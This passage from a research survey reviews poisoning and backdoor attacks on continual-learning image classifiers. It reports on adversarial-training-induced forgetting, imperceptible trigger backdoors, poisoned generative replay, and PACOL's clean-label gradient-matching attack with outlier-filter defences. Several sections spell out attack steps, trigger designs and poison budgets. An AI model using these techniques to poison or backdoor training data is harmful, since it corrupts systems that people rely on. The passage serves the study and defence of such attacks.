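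GEM's stricter checks also have a drawback. As tasks accumulate on Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR, GEM detects a violation at almost every step, while A-GEM's violation rate levels off much lower. A compromise called S-GEM checks one randomly chosen earlier task per step. It scored 88.2% on Permuted MNIST, close to the others, but only 56.2% on Split CIFAR, about five points below GEM. If an attacker used a harmful gradient to target one earlier task, S-GEM would not check that task on most steps, although the attacker could not predict which steps those would be.

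All of these attacks require current-task images whose training gradient points in a chosen direction. Finding such images while keeping their labels correct is a separate problem, which researchers began studying in 2022.

### Forgetting from adversarial training

Evidence that altered images can speed up forgetting also comes from research on defence. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to evasion by training it on images perturbed with PGD, with their correct labels. In the published version of *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied it to continual learners that replay stored examples. They used Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of photographs into five tasks, and measured forgetting on clean test images. In the class-incremental setting, the results were:

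| Forgetting on clean images (points) | 200 stored: ordinary | 200 stored: adversarial | 5,120 stored: ordinary | 5,120 stored: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 60.00 | 80.58 | 15.35 | 37.72 |
| DER | 38.75 | 65.67 | 10.57 | 40.40 |
| DER++ | 32.17 | 46.67 | 7.32 | 23.68 |
| X-DER | 12.29 | 25.13 | 4.33 | 38.92 |

DER and its two extensions store the network's earlier outputs as well as the images. Adversarial training increased forgetting for every method and both memory sizes. The larger memory reduced total forgetting for the first three methods, but under adversarial training X-DER forgot more with the larger memory than with the smaller one. When the network received the task's identity at test time, adversarial training still more than doubled forgetting under experience replay with 200 stored examples, from 5.00 to 10.23 points.

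Mi and colleagues trace the effect to the gradient on the network's scores for old classes. For an image from the current task, the gradient of the loss with respect to an old class's score equals the probability the network gives that class. A training update pushes the score down in proportion. Suppose the network gives a clean photograph of a truck a 2% probability of being a cat, an old class, and gives the perturbed photograph 30%. The update on the perturbed photograph then pushes the cat score down 15 times as hard as the update on the clean one. Repeated over a whole task, this teaches the network to avoid predicting old classes. In their measurements, adversarial images consistently produced larger gradients than clean images.

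Adversarial training also makes any task harder to learn, so not all of the lost accuracy is due to forgetting. When a network was trained on all ten classes at once, its accuracy on clean images fell from 91.81% to 79.33%, or 12.5 points. With experience replay and 200 stored examples, accuracy fell from 48.80% to 28.18%, or 20.6 points. The larger drop is consistent with extra damage from sequential training, though the two networks started from very different accuracies.

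To reduce the effect, Mi and colleagues lower the scores of old classes by a set amount before computing the loss, so that current images push those scores down less during training. They also store only examples that resist attack. They run ten steps of PGD on each image and keep it as a candidate if fewer than five of those steps fool the network. The full method reduced forgetting on adversarial images by up to 34.17% for one type of network. The score adjustment could also weaken a poison that makes current images resemble old classes, but their experiments address evasion rather than poisoning.

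These results give poisoning research a baseline for ordinary adversarial images, which added 13 to 35 points of forgetting in the class-incremental runs. But the defender perturbed every training image, both current and stored, whereas a poisoner usually controls only some of them.

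## 2020–2023: backdoors and poisoned replay in later tasks

An attacker who cannot write to the episodic memory may still be able to add examples to a later task. Umer and Polikar attacked five learners this way in *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021). They used a pattern that people can't see, whereas their first attempt, in 2020, used a visible pattern, such as a small sub-image, and targeted only EWC.

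### A trigger in later tasks

In this backdoor attack, the learner first trains on clean data from the target task, which is task 1 of five. In each later task, the attacker adds the same faint frame to images amounting to about 1% of the training data, labels them all as class 0 and mixes them in with the clean data. The network learns to associate the frame with class 0. After training, the attacker adds the frame to test images from task 1, and the network assigns those to class 0 too. Umer and Polikar call the result a false memory, by analogy with people who misremember an event after being misled about it.

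The frame raises the pixels around the digit from 0 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network can detect such a small change because it is identical across hundreds of pixels. A frame five pixels wide covers 460 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. If a first-layer unit gives each pixel in the frame weight w, the frame adds 460 × 0.03 × w, or 13.8w, to the unit's input.

The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters but must control the labels of the added images. To attack EWC, its variant Online EWC and Synaptic Intelligence (SI), the attacker adds the frame to images from the later tasks, so no data from the target task is needed. Learners with generative replay keep rehearsing clean images of the target task, which works against the false association, so for these learners Umer and Polikar insert framed images from the target task into the later tasks. They report no replay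 experiment without these images, so it is unclear whether the attack needs them.

Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, poisoned only the last of the five tasks, again at 1% of its data. They also added two harder benchmarks, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. For color images, the trigger is a watermark. The attacker copies the image, puts a bright frame on the copy, and adds the copy to the original at 1% strength.

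The table shows accuracy on task 1 in the domain-incremental setting. In the attacked runs, every task 1 test image outside class 0 carries the trigger. "DGR" is deep generative replay. Its distillation variant labels generated images with the old network's full set of class probabilities instead of only the most probable class.

| Benchmark | Learner | No attack (%) | Tasks 2–5 poisoned (%) | Only task 5 poisoned (%) |
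|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | EWC | 88 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Online EWC | 87 | 10 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | SI | 88 | 11 | 14 |
| Rotated MNIST | DGR | 96 | 12 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | DGR with distillation | 97 | 11 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | DGR | 96 | 45 | 46 |
| Split MNIST | DGR with distillation | 99 | 45 | 45 |
| Split SVHN | DGR | 63 | – | 14 |
| Split SVHN | DGR with distillation | 55 | – | 15 |
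| Split CIFAR-10 | DGR | 81 | – | 40 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | DGR with distillation | 80 | – | 34 |

Poisoning one task worked about as well as poisoning four. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed within about two points of the unattacked run on rotated MNIST. On the harder benchmarks it changed by up to four points, sometimes increasing. In the class-incremental setting, the 2021 attack cut DGR's accuracy on task 1 from 73% to 9% on rotated MNIST and from 84% to 42% on split MNIST.

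The remaining accuracy comes almost entirely from class 0, whose images carry no trigger. Zeros make up 9.8% of the MNIST test set, so a perfect attack on all ten digits leaves at most 9.8% accuracy. On split MNIST, task 1 contains only zeros and ones, so a perfect attack leaves at most about 46%. The attack that left 45% in the table therefore succeeded almost completely. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 98% to 100% of the triggered images.

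Umer and Polikar left the regularization-based learners out of the split MNIST tests because those learners fail there even without an attack. For the same reason, they did not test generative replay on SVHN or CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting. The results therefore cover only fairly easy problems.

### Why the safeguards let the trigger through

EWC gives almost no protection against this trigger. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its input pixel. If a border pixel is black in every image of an earlier task, that gradient is always zero, so EWC assigns the weight no importance. SI does the same, because changing a weight with zero gradient does not reduce the loss. The attacker's frame acts through these weights, which the penalty leaves free to change.

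Replay doesn't contradict the false association either. In the learners that Umer and Polikar attacked, the loss gives current data a weight of 1/T and replayed data a weight of 1 − 1/T, where T is the number of tasks so far. By the fifth task, poison that makes up 1% of the current data has about 0.2% of the total weight. The attack still worked, probably because no correctly labelled image contains the frame. The network can fit the clean and poisoned images at the same time.

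Once the network has learned the false association, its safeguard against forgetting should help preserve it. EWC would calculate importance weights from the poisoned data and then protect the parameters that detect the frame. If a generator reproduced framed images for replay, the network would train on them again. Umer and Polikar therefore describe the attack as turning the learner's ability to retain knowledge against it.

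Their experiments do not test this retention directly. The 2021 attack renews the poison in every later task, and the 2022 attack poisons the final task, so no training follows it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023) provides better evidence. It tests 11 learners, using a 6 × 6 checkerboard in the corner of the image as the trigger, and poisons either the first task or the last. Backdoors planted in the first task had to survive training on all the later ones. In both cases, the trigger worked on images from any task, even when only about 0.1% of samples were poisoned or when the learner knew which task each image came from.

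Researchers have since studied backdoor persistence directly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani design two backdoors to last through later updates and argue that earlier work paid little attention to the effect of those updates. In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho argue that the strong memory of prompt-based learners may also preserve poisoned knowledge.

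### False memory is not the same as forgetting

A learner with a backdoor can still retain what it learned from the target task, so its errors on triggered images do not count as forgetting. Umer and Polikar expect the poisoned network to correctly classify most images without the trigger frame. If it does, the backdoor does not harm a user who never encounters the frame.

The measured damage therefore depends on how many test images carry the trigger. Umer and Polikar say this lets the adversary control the amount of forgetting. The calculation below uses their 2021 results and assumes that accuracy on clean images from task 1 is unchanged. Accuracy then falls linearly from the unattacked score to the fully triggered score as the share of triggered images rises.

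| Share of images outside class 0 with the trigger | EWC, rotated MNIST (%) | DGR, rotated MNIST (%) | DGR, split MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| 10% | 80 | 87 | 91 |
| 25% | 69 | 75 | 83 |
| 50% | 49 | 54 | 70 |
| 100% | 10 | 12 | 45 |

The same trained network could thus appear to have lost 8 or 78 points, depending on a choice made after training. This is a good reason to report both accuracy on clean images from the target task, which measures forgetting, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images that the network misclassifies as the attacker intended.

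Umer and Polikar's tables omit the attacked network's clean accuracy on task 1. Clean accuracy on the other tasks barely changed, which suggests that it held up on task 1 too, but the CIFAR-10 results leave some doubt. Task 1 has two classes with equal numbers of test images. Under DGR with distillation, the network misclassified all the triggered images, so the 34% of test images that it classified correctly must all belong to the untouched class. Its accuracy on that class was therefore 68%, while the unattacked network scored 80% on the two classes together. The poison may have caused some real forgetting, or the untouched class may be the harder one.

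The experiments also do not test a cleanly trained network on triggered images. Changing border pixels by 0.03 probably has little effect by itself, but only this control would rule out a larger one.

### A visible decoy as a defence

Hiding the trigger also makes it weak, and Umer and Polikar's later defence exploits this. Umer's doctoral dissertation, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2023), proposes training the network on a visible pattern strong enough to overpower the attacker's faint one. The defender picks this pattern at random and does not need to know the target task, the false label, or the trigger's shape, size or position. The defence leaves poisoned examples in the training data and tries to make the network classify triggered images correctly anyway, whereas most defences look for poisoned examples and remove them.

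A journal article with the same title, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), tests the defence on learners that replay stored or generated examples, using versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its abstract claims a considerable improvement in robustness but gives no accuracy figures. The article presents the defence as a counter to imperceptible triggers, and the decoy depends on those triggers being weak. An attacker who used a stronger, visible trigger would remove that weakness.

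### Using a backdoor to cause real forgetting

A backdoor can also reduce accuracy on clean images if the learner later rehearses the false labels without the trigger. Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) used this idea to build the attack in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*. They describe it as the first poisoning attack to promote forgetting in continual learning, although gradient reversion had been used against A-GEM's stored examples three years earlier.

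Their attacker poisons the target task while the learner is training on it, and the damage appears during later tasks. Suppose that the first task is to distinguish zeros from ones:

1. The attacker adds triggers to some zeros and labels them as ones.
2. The classifier learns to call a zero a one only when it carries a trigger. It still classifies clean zeros correctly, so its test accuracy looks normal.
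3. A generator trains on the same data, but fails to reproduce the triggers. When asked for ones, it sometimes produces plain zeros.
4. During the next task, the classifier rehearses these plain zeros with the label "one" and begins to misclassify real zeros.

By the time anyone notices, the learner no longer has the original data for the first task.

The attack fails if the generator copies the triggers faithfully, because the classifier then rehearses the same backdoor and stays accurate on clean images. A fixed trigger is therefore useless. Kang and colleagues adapt an existing method, the input-aware backdoor, in which a neural network creates a different trigger for each image. They train it together with a surrogate classifier on three kinds of examples:

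- With probability 0.25, an image x receives a trigger computed from x itself, along with a wrong label.
- With probability 0.15, x receives a trigger computed from a different image but keeps its correct label. These "cross-trigger" examples teach the classifier that a trigger works only on its own image.
- Otherwise, x and its label stay unchanged.

Another loss term penalizes the trigger network for giving similar triggers to different images. It is the distance between two images divided by the distance between their triggers, so it grows as the triggers become more alike. Each trigger may change 5% of an image's pixels.

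The attacker does not see the victim's parameters or its replayed images, but trains a substitute classifier and generator that closely resemble the victim's. The attack requires much more poisoned data than Umer and Polikar's. In the main experiments, the attacker alters about 40% of each task's training data and mislabels 25%.

### Does the generator really drop the triggers?

Kang and colleagues tested this on split MNIST by training detectors, each about 97% accurate, to recognize triggers in generated images. With a fixed white square as the trigger, the share of generated images containing it closely matched the share in the training data. With input-aware triggers, only 40% of generated images contained a trigger, even when 90% of the training images did.

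They then trained a new classifier only on generated images and tested it on real images with triggers. The fixed square caused a misclassification every time. The input-aware triggers never worked, so the generated images had preserved too little of them to teach the classifier a backdoor.

Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way each trigger depends on its image, which makes the rule hard for a generator of limited capacity to learn from the available examples, though they leave a theoretical account to future work. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference, because a generator easily reproduced shapes with random colors and positions. If their explanation is right, a more capable generator might copy the triggers, and the learner would then keep a backdoor but forget less.

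### How much accuracy the attack destroys

On split MNIST, accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell to around 25%. Earlier-task accuracy fell to zero without replay and stayed high with clean replay. Flipping 25% of the labels without adding triggers pushed accuracy on the current task below 20% from the second task onward, which would be easy to notice.

After a model learned to classify FashionMNIST's images of clothing and then MNIST, its accuracy on FashionMNIST was 14% without replay, 66% with clean replay and 17% with poisoned replay. The attack removed 49 of the 52 points that replay had added. On CIFAR-10 it removed the whole benefit, reducing accuracy on earlier tasks to 0%. Results were similar on Permuted MNIST and on a sequence of ten tasks built from handwritten letters and digits. The attack also worked when the generator was a variational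 autoencoder instead, reducing accuracy on FashionMNIST from 91% to 27%.

Smaller amounts of poison gave less consistent results. On split MNIST, accuracy on earlier tasks fell to about 30% with 15% mislabelled examples and 10% cross-trigger examples, but stayed above 70% with 5% of each. Yet accuracy fell from 90% to 35% in another experiment with 5% of each, where the attacker's substitute classifier had a different architecture from the victim's. An attacker who knows less about the victim should not do better with the same amount of poison. The result may be due to differences between the networks or between training runs, and it makes 5% an unreliable estimate of how much poison the attack needs.

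### What the learner rehearses

Kang and colleagues' analysis of the replayed data only partly supports the idea that mislabelled images cause the forgetting. They used a classifier trained on clean MNIST to check the generated images after the fifth task, and found that 24% did not match their labels. But few of these mismatches were recognizable digits from the first task with the wrong label. Only about 5% of the images classified as zeros had another label, as did about 11% of those classified as ones. Error rates that low would not normally cut accuracy on the first task to 25%.

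The poor quality of the generated images may account for much of the remaining damage. Kang and colleagues observe that the generator tends to turn the triggers into random noise, and that the backdoors make its images worse. Replayed images that no longer resemble the old task stop protecting it, even if their labels are correct. This would also explain why accuracy under attack approached the level without replay but did not fall clearly below it. The paper does not include a run with the same triggers but correct labels throughout, which would separate the effect of poor images from that of wrong labels.

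The attack also depends on where the replayed labels come from. Kang and colleagues use conditional generators, which produce an image to match a given label, so a wrong label in the training data passes directly into replay. In Shin and colleagues' original design, the old classifier labels each generated image. That classifier is still accurate on images without triggers, so it would probably label a plain zero correctly and undo the attacker's mislabelling. It could not repair a noisy image, however. Kang and colleagues did not test this design.

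### Defences against poisoned replay

Kang and colleagues tried filtering the replayed images by running a ν-SVM on the classifier's internal features. A ν-SVM is an outlier detector in which ν sets the approximate share of examples to reject, and they tested values of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The filter helped slightly on split MNIST, most of all when ν was close to the true share of mislabelled examples, but accuracy on earlier tasks still fell below 50%, and on CIFAR-10 it fell to almost zero. The same filter easily removed clean images with flipped labels, so the distorted images from the poisoned generator are evidently harder to detect.

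Kang and colleagues also argue that the attack would withstand neural cleansing, a defence that searches for one pattern that turns every image into a chosen class. Each input-aware trigger works only on its own image, so no such pattern should exist. They report that neural cleansing easily found and repaired fixed patterns, even when their position varied, but could hardly detect input-aware triggers. They give no figures for this and refer to the earlier paper that introduced those triggers for detailed experiments. Umer and Polikar's decoy would do little against this attack, because the test images carry no trigger for it to overpower.

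Checking the incoming data might work better than either. The triggers are faint enough that a person can still read the digit, so in the main experiments a reviewer comparing images with their labels would find about one in four labels wrong.

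## 2022–2023: correctly labelled examples that imitate a harmful gradient

Label flipping, in which the attacker adds mislabelled images of the target task to the data for a later task, is powerful but easy to spot. Li and Ditzler (2022), in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, therefore looked for correctly labelled images that would have a similar effect on training, and they extended the method in *PACOL* the following year. (Liu and Ditzler are the same two people. The public listing for *PACOL* gives the first author as Huayu Li, while the paper itself prints Liu.)

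### Why flipped labels work

The attacker flips a label by replacing the correct class with another chosen at random. Some earlier attacks on single-task models search for the most damaging labels to flip, but Liu and Ditzler found random flips strong enough.

A linear classifier shows why training on these examples raises the old loss. Suppose the classifier gives class k the probability pₖ for an image x, and let y be the correct label and y′ the wrong one. The inner product of the gradients for the two labels is

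|x|² (Σₖ pₖ² − p_y − p_y′)

If the correct class has the highest probability, Σₖ pₖ² is at most p_y, so the product is negative and a small step on the mislabelled image raises the loss for the correct label. With ten classes, if the correct one has probability 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the product is −0.1 |x|². The attacker can find this direction without optimization by computing the gradient with the wrong label.

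As in A-GEM's memory, one example with a flipped label can cancel the gradients of about 99 correctly labelled ones once the network assigns 99% probability to the correct answers. In ordinary training, correctly labelled examples of the same task would counteract the change. A regularization-based learner no longer has those examples, so only its penalty resists it. Liu and Ditzler's claim that label flipping does much more damage to continual learners than to models trained on a fixed data set fits this reasoning, but their tables include no model trained on a fixed data set for comparison.

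### Matching the gradient with correct labels

Li and Ditzler then forbid the attacker to change labels or insert images from the target task. The attacker may only alter images from the current task, each pixel by at most ε. Let m be the gradient that the mislabelled target images would produce, and let q be the gradient of the altered current images with their correct labels. If q equals m, one update on the altered images changes the parameters exactly as one update on the mislabelled images would. The attacker therefore searches for a perturbation δ of the current images that solves

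minimize D(q(δ), m), with every pixel change between −ε and ε

*PACOL* uses two versions of the distance D:

- squared distance: D = |q − m|²
- negative cosine similarity: D = −(q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The procedure runs as follows:

1. The attacker computes m at the model's current parameters, using target images with wrong labels.
2. The attacker computes q, using current-task images with correct labels.
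3. The attacker finds how D changes with each pixel, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces D, and clips the result to stay within ε of the original image.
4. After 40 repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the altered images, which moves its parameters.
5. The attacker recomputes m at the new parameters and starts again. Liu and Ditzler use ten rounds against regularization-based learners and fifteen against generative replay.

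Step 3 is PGD, but since q is already a gradient, the attacker has to differentiate it again, with respect to the pixels. The algorithm printed in *PACOL* probably lacks a minus sign, because it moves the pixels in the direction that increases D, and the attacker wants to decrease D. The 2022 algorithm has the same line, but applies it to the cosine similarity, which the attacker wants to increase.

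The 2022 attack uses only the cosine form and takes 240 steps at a single setting of the parameters. Li and Ditzler report that it poisons a batch of 500 images in about 1.8 seconds on a graphics processor. *PACOL* uses extra rounds because the victim's parameters change during training, so a perturbation matched at the start may not match later.

The derivation considers one gradient step and ignores both the regularization penalty and replay. The penalty has no effect on the first step but matters more as the parameters move away from their old values. A clean gradient constraint would remove an opposing gradient to first order, but neither paper tests a learner with such a constraint.

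### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters and the mislabelled images give the gradient m = (3, 4). The true gradient of the old loss is r = (−0.3, −0.4), which points the opposite way and is much shorter because the model has already learned the old task. With a learning rate of 0.1, an update on a gradient q changes the old loss by about −0.1 (r · q).

| Gradient q of the altered images | Cosine similarity to m | Squared distance from m | Change in the old loss |
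|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), a perfect match | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2 | +0.24 |
| (1.5, 2) | 1 | 6.25 | +0.125 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 25.25 | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The gradient (4, 3) closely matches the harmful gradient and does nearly as much harm as flipped labels. Although (4, −3) is the same length, it matches poorly and, to first order, does no harm.

The two distances rank the rows in between differently. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it ranks (1.5, 2) above (4, 3), even though (1.5, 2) does about half as much damage. Squared distance takes length into account, but an attacker who starts at (4, −3) can halve it just by shrinking the gradient to (0.4, −0.3), which is no more harmful.

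In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues had already used gradient matching to make an ordinary image classifier misclassify one chosen test image. They prefer cosine similarity because the length of gradients varies too much during training for an attacker to match it throughout, but they found that squared distance gives a stronger attack on small networks, especially thin ones. Liu and Ditzler's choices fit this pattern. They use squared distance on all the MNIST benchmarks and cosine similarity on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the networks are deeper.

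Geiping and colleagues also prove a condition under which matching works. Let G be the gradient of everything the victim trains on in one step, and let m be the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower, which in a forgetting attack is the loss on the mislabelled target images. The step lowers the attacker's loss if

α K < β · cos(G, m) · |G| / |m|

where α is the learning rate, K bounds how quickly m changes as the parameters move, and β is any fixed number below 1. The cosine must be positive, and a poorer match works only with smaller steps. Note that the condition concerns G and not the gradient of the poison alone. With 1% poison, the clean images contribute to G as well and can cancel the attack.

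The proof assumes that the two gradients stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker enforces this only at selected parameter settings. Geiping and colleagues found that the alignment in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, stayed positive when 1% of the data was poisoned but soon turned negative in a clean run. Neither of the later papers measures whether the same holds for a continual learner, where a penalty or replayed images also contribute to the update.

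### What limits the imitation

Having to use correct labels restricts the attacker even when the optimization goes well. In a linear classifier that separates zeros from ones, a zero from the target task labelled "one" gives a gradient of roughly −x, where x is the image. To produce the same gradient with a correct label, the attacker needs a one from the current task that looks like that zero and that the classifier also classifies as a zero. Geiping and colleagues make the same point about networks in general, noting that without a limit on the perturbation, the best poison is a copy of the target image.

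Liu and Ditzler's ε of 0.1 is far too small for that, because it limits the perturbation to about a third of the norm of a typical MNIST image. The attacker has to rely on the extra freedom that a deep network gives, as in the attacks on A-GEM's memory.

Clean-label poison is probably also limited because its harmful gradient doesn't last. A mislabelled zero contradicts the old task, so the network can't fit both, and the harmful gradient returns whenever the network recovers. An altered image with a correct label creates no such conflict, so the network may find parameters that fit the old task, the current task and the poison together. The poison's gradient would then fade, which would explain why clean-label poison does much less damage than label flipping in most of the experiments below.

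### The three levels of access

All the 2022 experiments are white-box. After each task, the attacker uses the learner's parameters to prepare poison for the next task. *PACOL* keeps this white-box attack and adds two weaker versions that match gradients on a surrogate network.

| Version | Model used to compute the poison | Target-task data | Current-task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The learner's own parameters | The learner's training data | Yes, and can alter some of it |
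| Grey-box | A surrogate with the same architecture but a different random start | A separate sample from the same task | Yes, and can alter some of it |
| Black-box | A surrogate with a different architecture | A separate sample from the same task | Yes, and can alter some of it |

In the black-box tests on Rotated MNIST, the regularization-based learners have 400 units in each hidden layer and the surrogate has 100. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the learner is a ResNet and the surrogate is a VGG network, which belongs to a different family of image classifiers.

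Even the black-box attacker needs enough examples of the target task to train a network on it and compute m. The weaker versions therefore reduce the need for the model much more than the need for data.

### How much accuracy the target task loses

Liu and Ditzler train each learner on five tasks, target task 1, and poison 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data for tasks 4 and 5. They set the budget ε to 0.1 against regularization-based learners and to 16/255 (about 0.06) against deep generative replay (DGR). The table gives final accuracy on clean images from task 1. The regularization results are averages over ten runs, and the margins are 95% intervals.

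| Learner and benchmark | Poison | Clean data (%) | White-box (%) | Grey-box (%) | Black-box (%) | Flipped labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotated MNIST | 5% | 63.2 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 1.9 | 57.5 ± 1.9 | 59.6 ± 2.2 | 33.0 ± 0.7 |
| Online EWC, Rotated MNIST | 5% | 64.8 ± 3.1 | 52.3 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 2.3 | 59.2 ± 1.0 | 32.4 ± 0.6 |
| SI, Rotated MNIST | 5% | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 42.4 ± 1.8 | 45.7 ± 1.0 | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 21.4 ± 0.3 |
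| DGR, Rotated MNIST | 1% | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.8 | 88.0 ± 0.6 | 89.4 ± 0.7 | 49.6 ± 5.5 |
| DGR, Split MNIST | 1% | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 71.9 ± 3.0 | 71.2 ± 2.5 | 72.5 ± 3.0 | 22.9 ± 1.6 |
| DGR, Split SVHN | 1% | 71.0 ± 2.0 | 68.8 ± 3.4 | 69.4 ± 3.4 | 64.5 ± 3.0 | 35.5 ± 4.9 |
| DGR, Split CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.3 ± 0.6 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 76.8 ± 0.7 | 77.3 ± 0.8 | 76.9 ± 0.9 |

Against EWC, white-box poison at 5% lowers accuracy by 7.5 points and label flipping lowers it by 30, so keeping the labels correct reduces the damage by about three-quarters. The proportion is similar on Split MNIST, where the clean-label attack lowers accuracy by 15 points with only 1% poison and label flipping lowers it by 64. On Split CIFAR-10, neither attack has much effect at 1%. Label flipping has a clear effect from 3%, where accuracy falls to 71.9%, while white-box poison leaves accuracy at 76.3% at 3% and 75.6% at 5%.

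Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. At 1% poison, EWC's accuracy on task 1 is 59.7% ± 2.2, and the difference from the clean run is about as large as its uncertainty. The same is true of the black-box attack on EWC at 5%. The white-box attack's drops in accuracy at 5% are clearer, and the drop on Split MNIST is far too large to be chance.

The attack is hard to detect from accuracy on the current task. On Split MNIST, accuracy on task 5 is 98.1% both with clean data and with 1% white-box poison. The poison can also lower accuracy on earlier tasks that it does not target. When the tasks are rotations of the same digits, SI loses about six points on task 2 with 5% white-box poison, which is unsurprising because the tasks are so similar.

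Flipped labels teach the learner to swap the names of the two digits rather than forget the difference between them. With 5% mislabelled examples, accuracy on the first Split MNIST task, which has two classes, falls to 4.3%. A network that could no longer tell the digits apart would score about 50%. This one must still distinguish them, because reversing its answers would give 95.7%. The clean-label attack at 5% leaves accuracy at 65.7%, between the clean score and chance, which looks more like forgetting.

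Liu and Ditzler conclude that generative replay is more vulnerable than regularization. With 1% flipped labels on Rotated MNIST, DGR loses 44 points and EWC only two. Replay may spread the damage, because in the original design the old classifier labels the replayed images. If poison in task 4 corrupted that classifier, the classifier would mislabel generated images of the target task during task 5. But the learners in this comparison also use different networks (convolutional for DGR and fully connected for EWC), which may explain part of the gap.

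### Does the match itself cause the damage?

Liu and Ditzler say that white-box poison causes the largest drop of the three versions, which is true for the regularization-based learners at 5% but not everywhere. Black-box poison leaves lower accuracy than white-box poison against SI at 3% (47.8% against 49.3%), on Split SVHN at 1% (64.5% against 68.8%) and on Split MNIST at 5% (63.7% against 65.7%). The margins overlap in each case, so black-box poison isn't reliably better, but it does as well as white-box poison in these cases even though the attacker computes it on a different network.

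One possible explanation is that matched gradients transfer well between networks, although Geiping and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the architecture. Their poison computed on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against another ResNet-18, 36% against a MobileNet and only 8% against a VGG network. Another is that part of the damage comes from training on perturbed images of any kind, in which case the network used to compute the perturbation would hardly matter. *PACOL* does not include a noise control that would distinguish between these explanations.

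The results for DGR on Rotated MNIST are another reason to want one. Accuracy on task 5 is 94.5% in the clean run, 94.7% with 1% flipped labels, and between 96.7% and 97.1% in every run with clean-label poison. Altering 1% of the images should not improve accuracy on the current task by more than two points. The clean-label runs may have used slightly different training settings that fitted the later tasks more closely and would have caused extra forgetting of task 1 even without an attack. Split MNIST shows no such shift, so its 15-point loss is better evidence of the attack's effect.

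The 2022 experiments poison every task after the first, at higher rates, and accuracy again declines gradually. On MNIST Fellowship, a sequence of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, EWC's accuracy on the digits falls from 66.7% with clean data to 61.2% with 5% poison, 56.3% with 10% and 53.3% with 15%. Flipping 10% of labels lowers it to 4.8%. The results for 20% poison are identical for EWC and Online EWC on all three tasks, including the error margins, so at least one set is probably a copying error. On Rotated MNIST, 20% poison lowers accuracy on task 1 by 14 points under SI, 10 under Online EWC and 6 under EWC. Li and Ditzler suggest that EWC holds up better because it keeps separate importance weights for each task.

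EWC's clean accuracy on Rotated MNIST averaged 84% over the five tasks in the 2022 paper but only 69% in the 2023 paper, where it was lower on every task. Both papers use the same learning rate and networks with two hidden layers of 400 units, but the 2023 paper raises the EWC penalty from 750 to 5,000. The stronger penalty apparently made the later tasks harder to learn without protecting the first. Neither paper tests a network with no protection against forgetting, so readers cannot tell how much of EWC's benefit the poison removes.

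Data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly shifting, cropping or mirroring training images, could also weaken the attack. Geiping and colleagues' poison succeeded in 100% of trials on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and in 32.5% when the victim used it. Success rose to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poison. Li and Ditzler describe no augmentation by either the attacker or the victim.

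### Whether outlier filters catch the poison

The main argument for clean-label poison is that it is harder to find. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data that includes gradient matching among its test attacks, notes that clean-label poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. The 2022 paper supports its own claim of stealth only with two-dimensional plots, in which poisoned and clean images lie close together. Liu and Ditzler test the claim with four outlier filters:

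- The norm filter removes the images farthest from the average of their class.
- A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the bulk of the data and removes what lies outside.
- An isolation forest splits the data at random and removes the images that few splits are enough to isolate.
- The local outlier factor compares how crowded an image's surroundings are with those of its neighbours.

Each filter works on raw pixels, deep features (the activations in the second-to-last layer of a network trained on the first task) or a t-SNE map, which compresses the data into a few dimensions.

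Liu and Ditzler poison 1% of the data in one later task. The "budget" in these tests is the share of the whole data set that the filter may remove, not the perturbation budget ε. The success rate is the share of the poisoned images that the filter removes. A filter that removed 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned ones, so each success rate should be compared with its budget.

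| Filter and features | Data | Flipped labels caught, 1% / 5% budget | PACOL caught, 1% / 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | Either | 1% / 5% | 1% / 5% |
| Norm, raw pixels | Rotated MNIST, zeros and ones | 58.6% / 98.5% | 1.6% / 7.8% |
| Isolation forest, t-SNE | Rotated MNIST, zeros and ones | 91.3% / 98.4% | 1.5% / 7.6% |
| One-class SVM, deep features | Rotated MNIST, zeros and ones | 43.2% / 66.0% | 13.6% / 18.2% |
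| Norm, deep features | Split CIFAR-10 | 32.7% / 57.6% | 0.8% / 4.5% |
| One-class SVM, deep features | Split CIFAR-10 | 24.3% / 52.9% | 33.7% / 57.7% |

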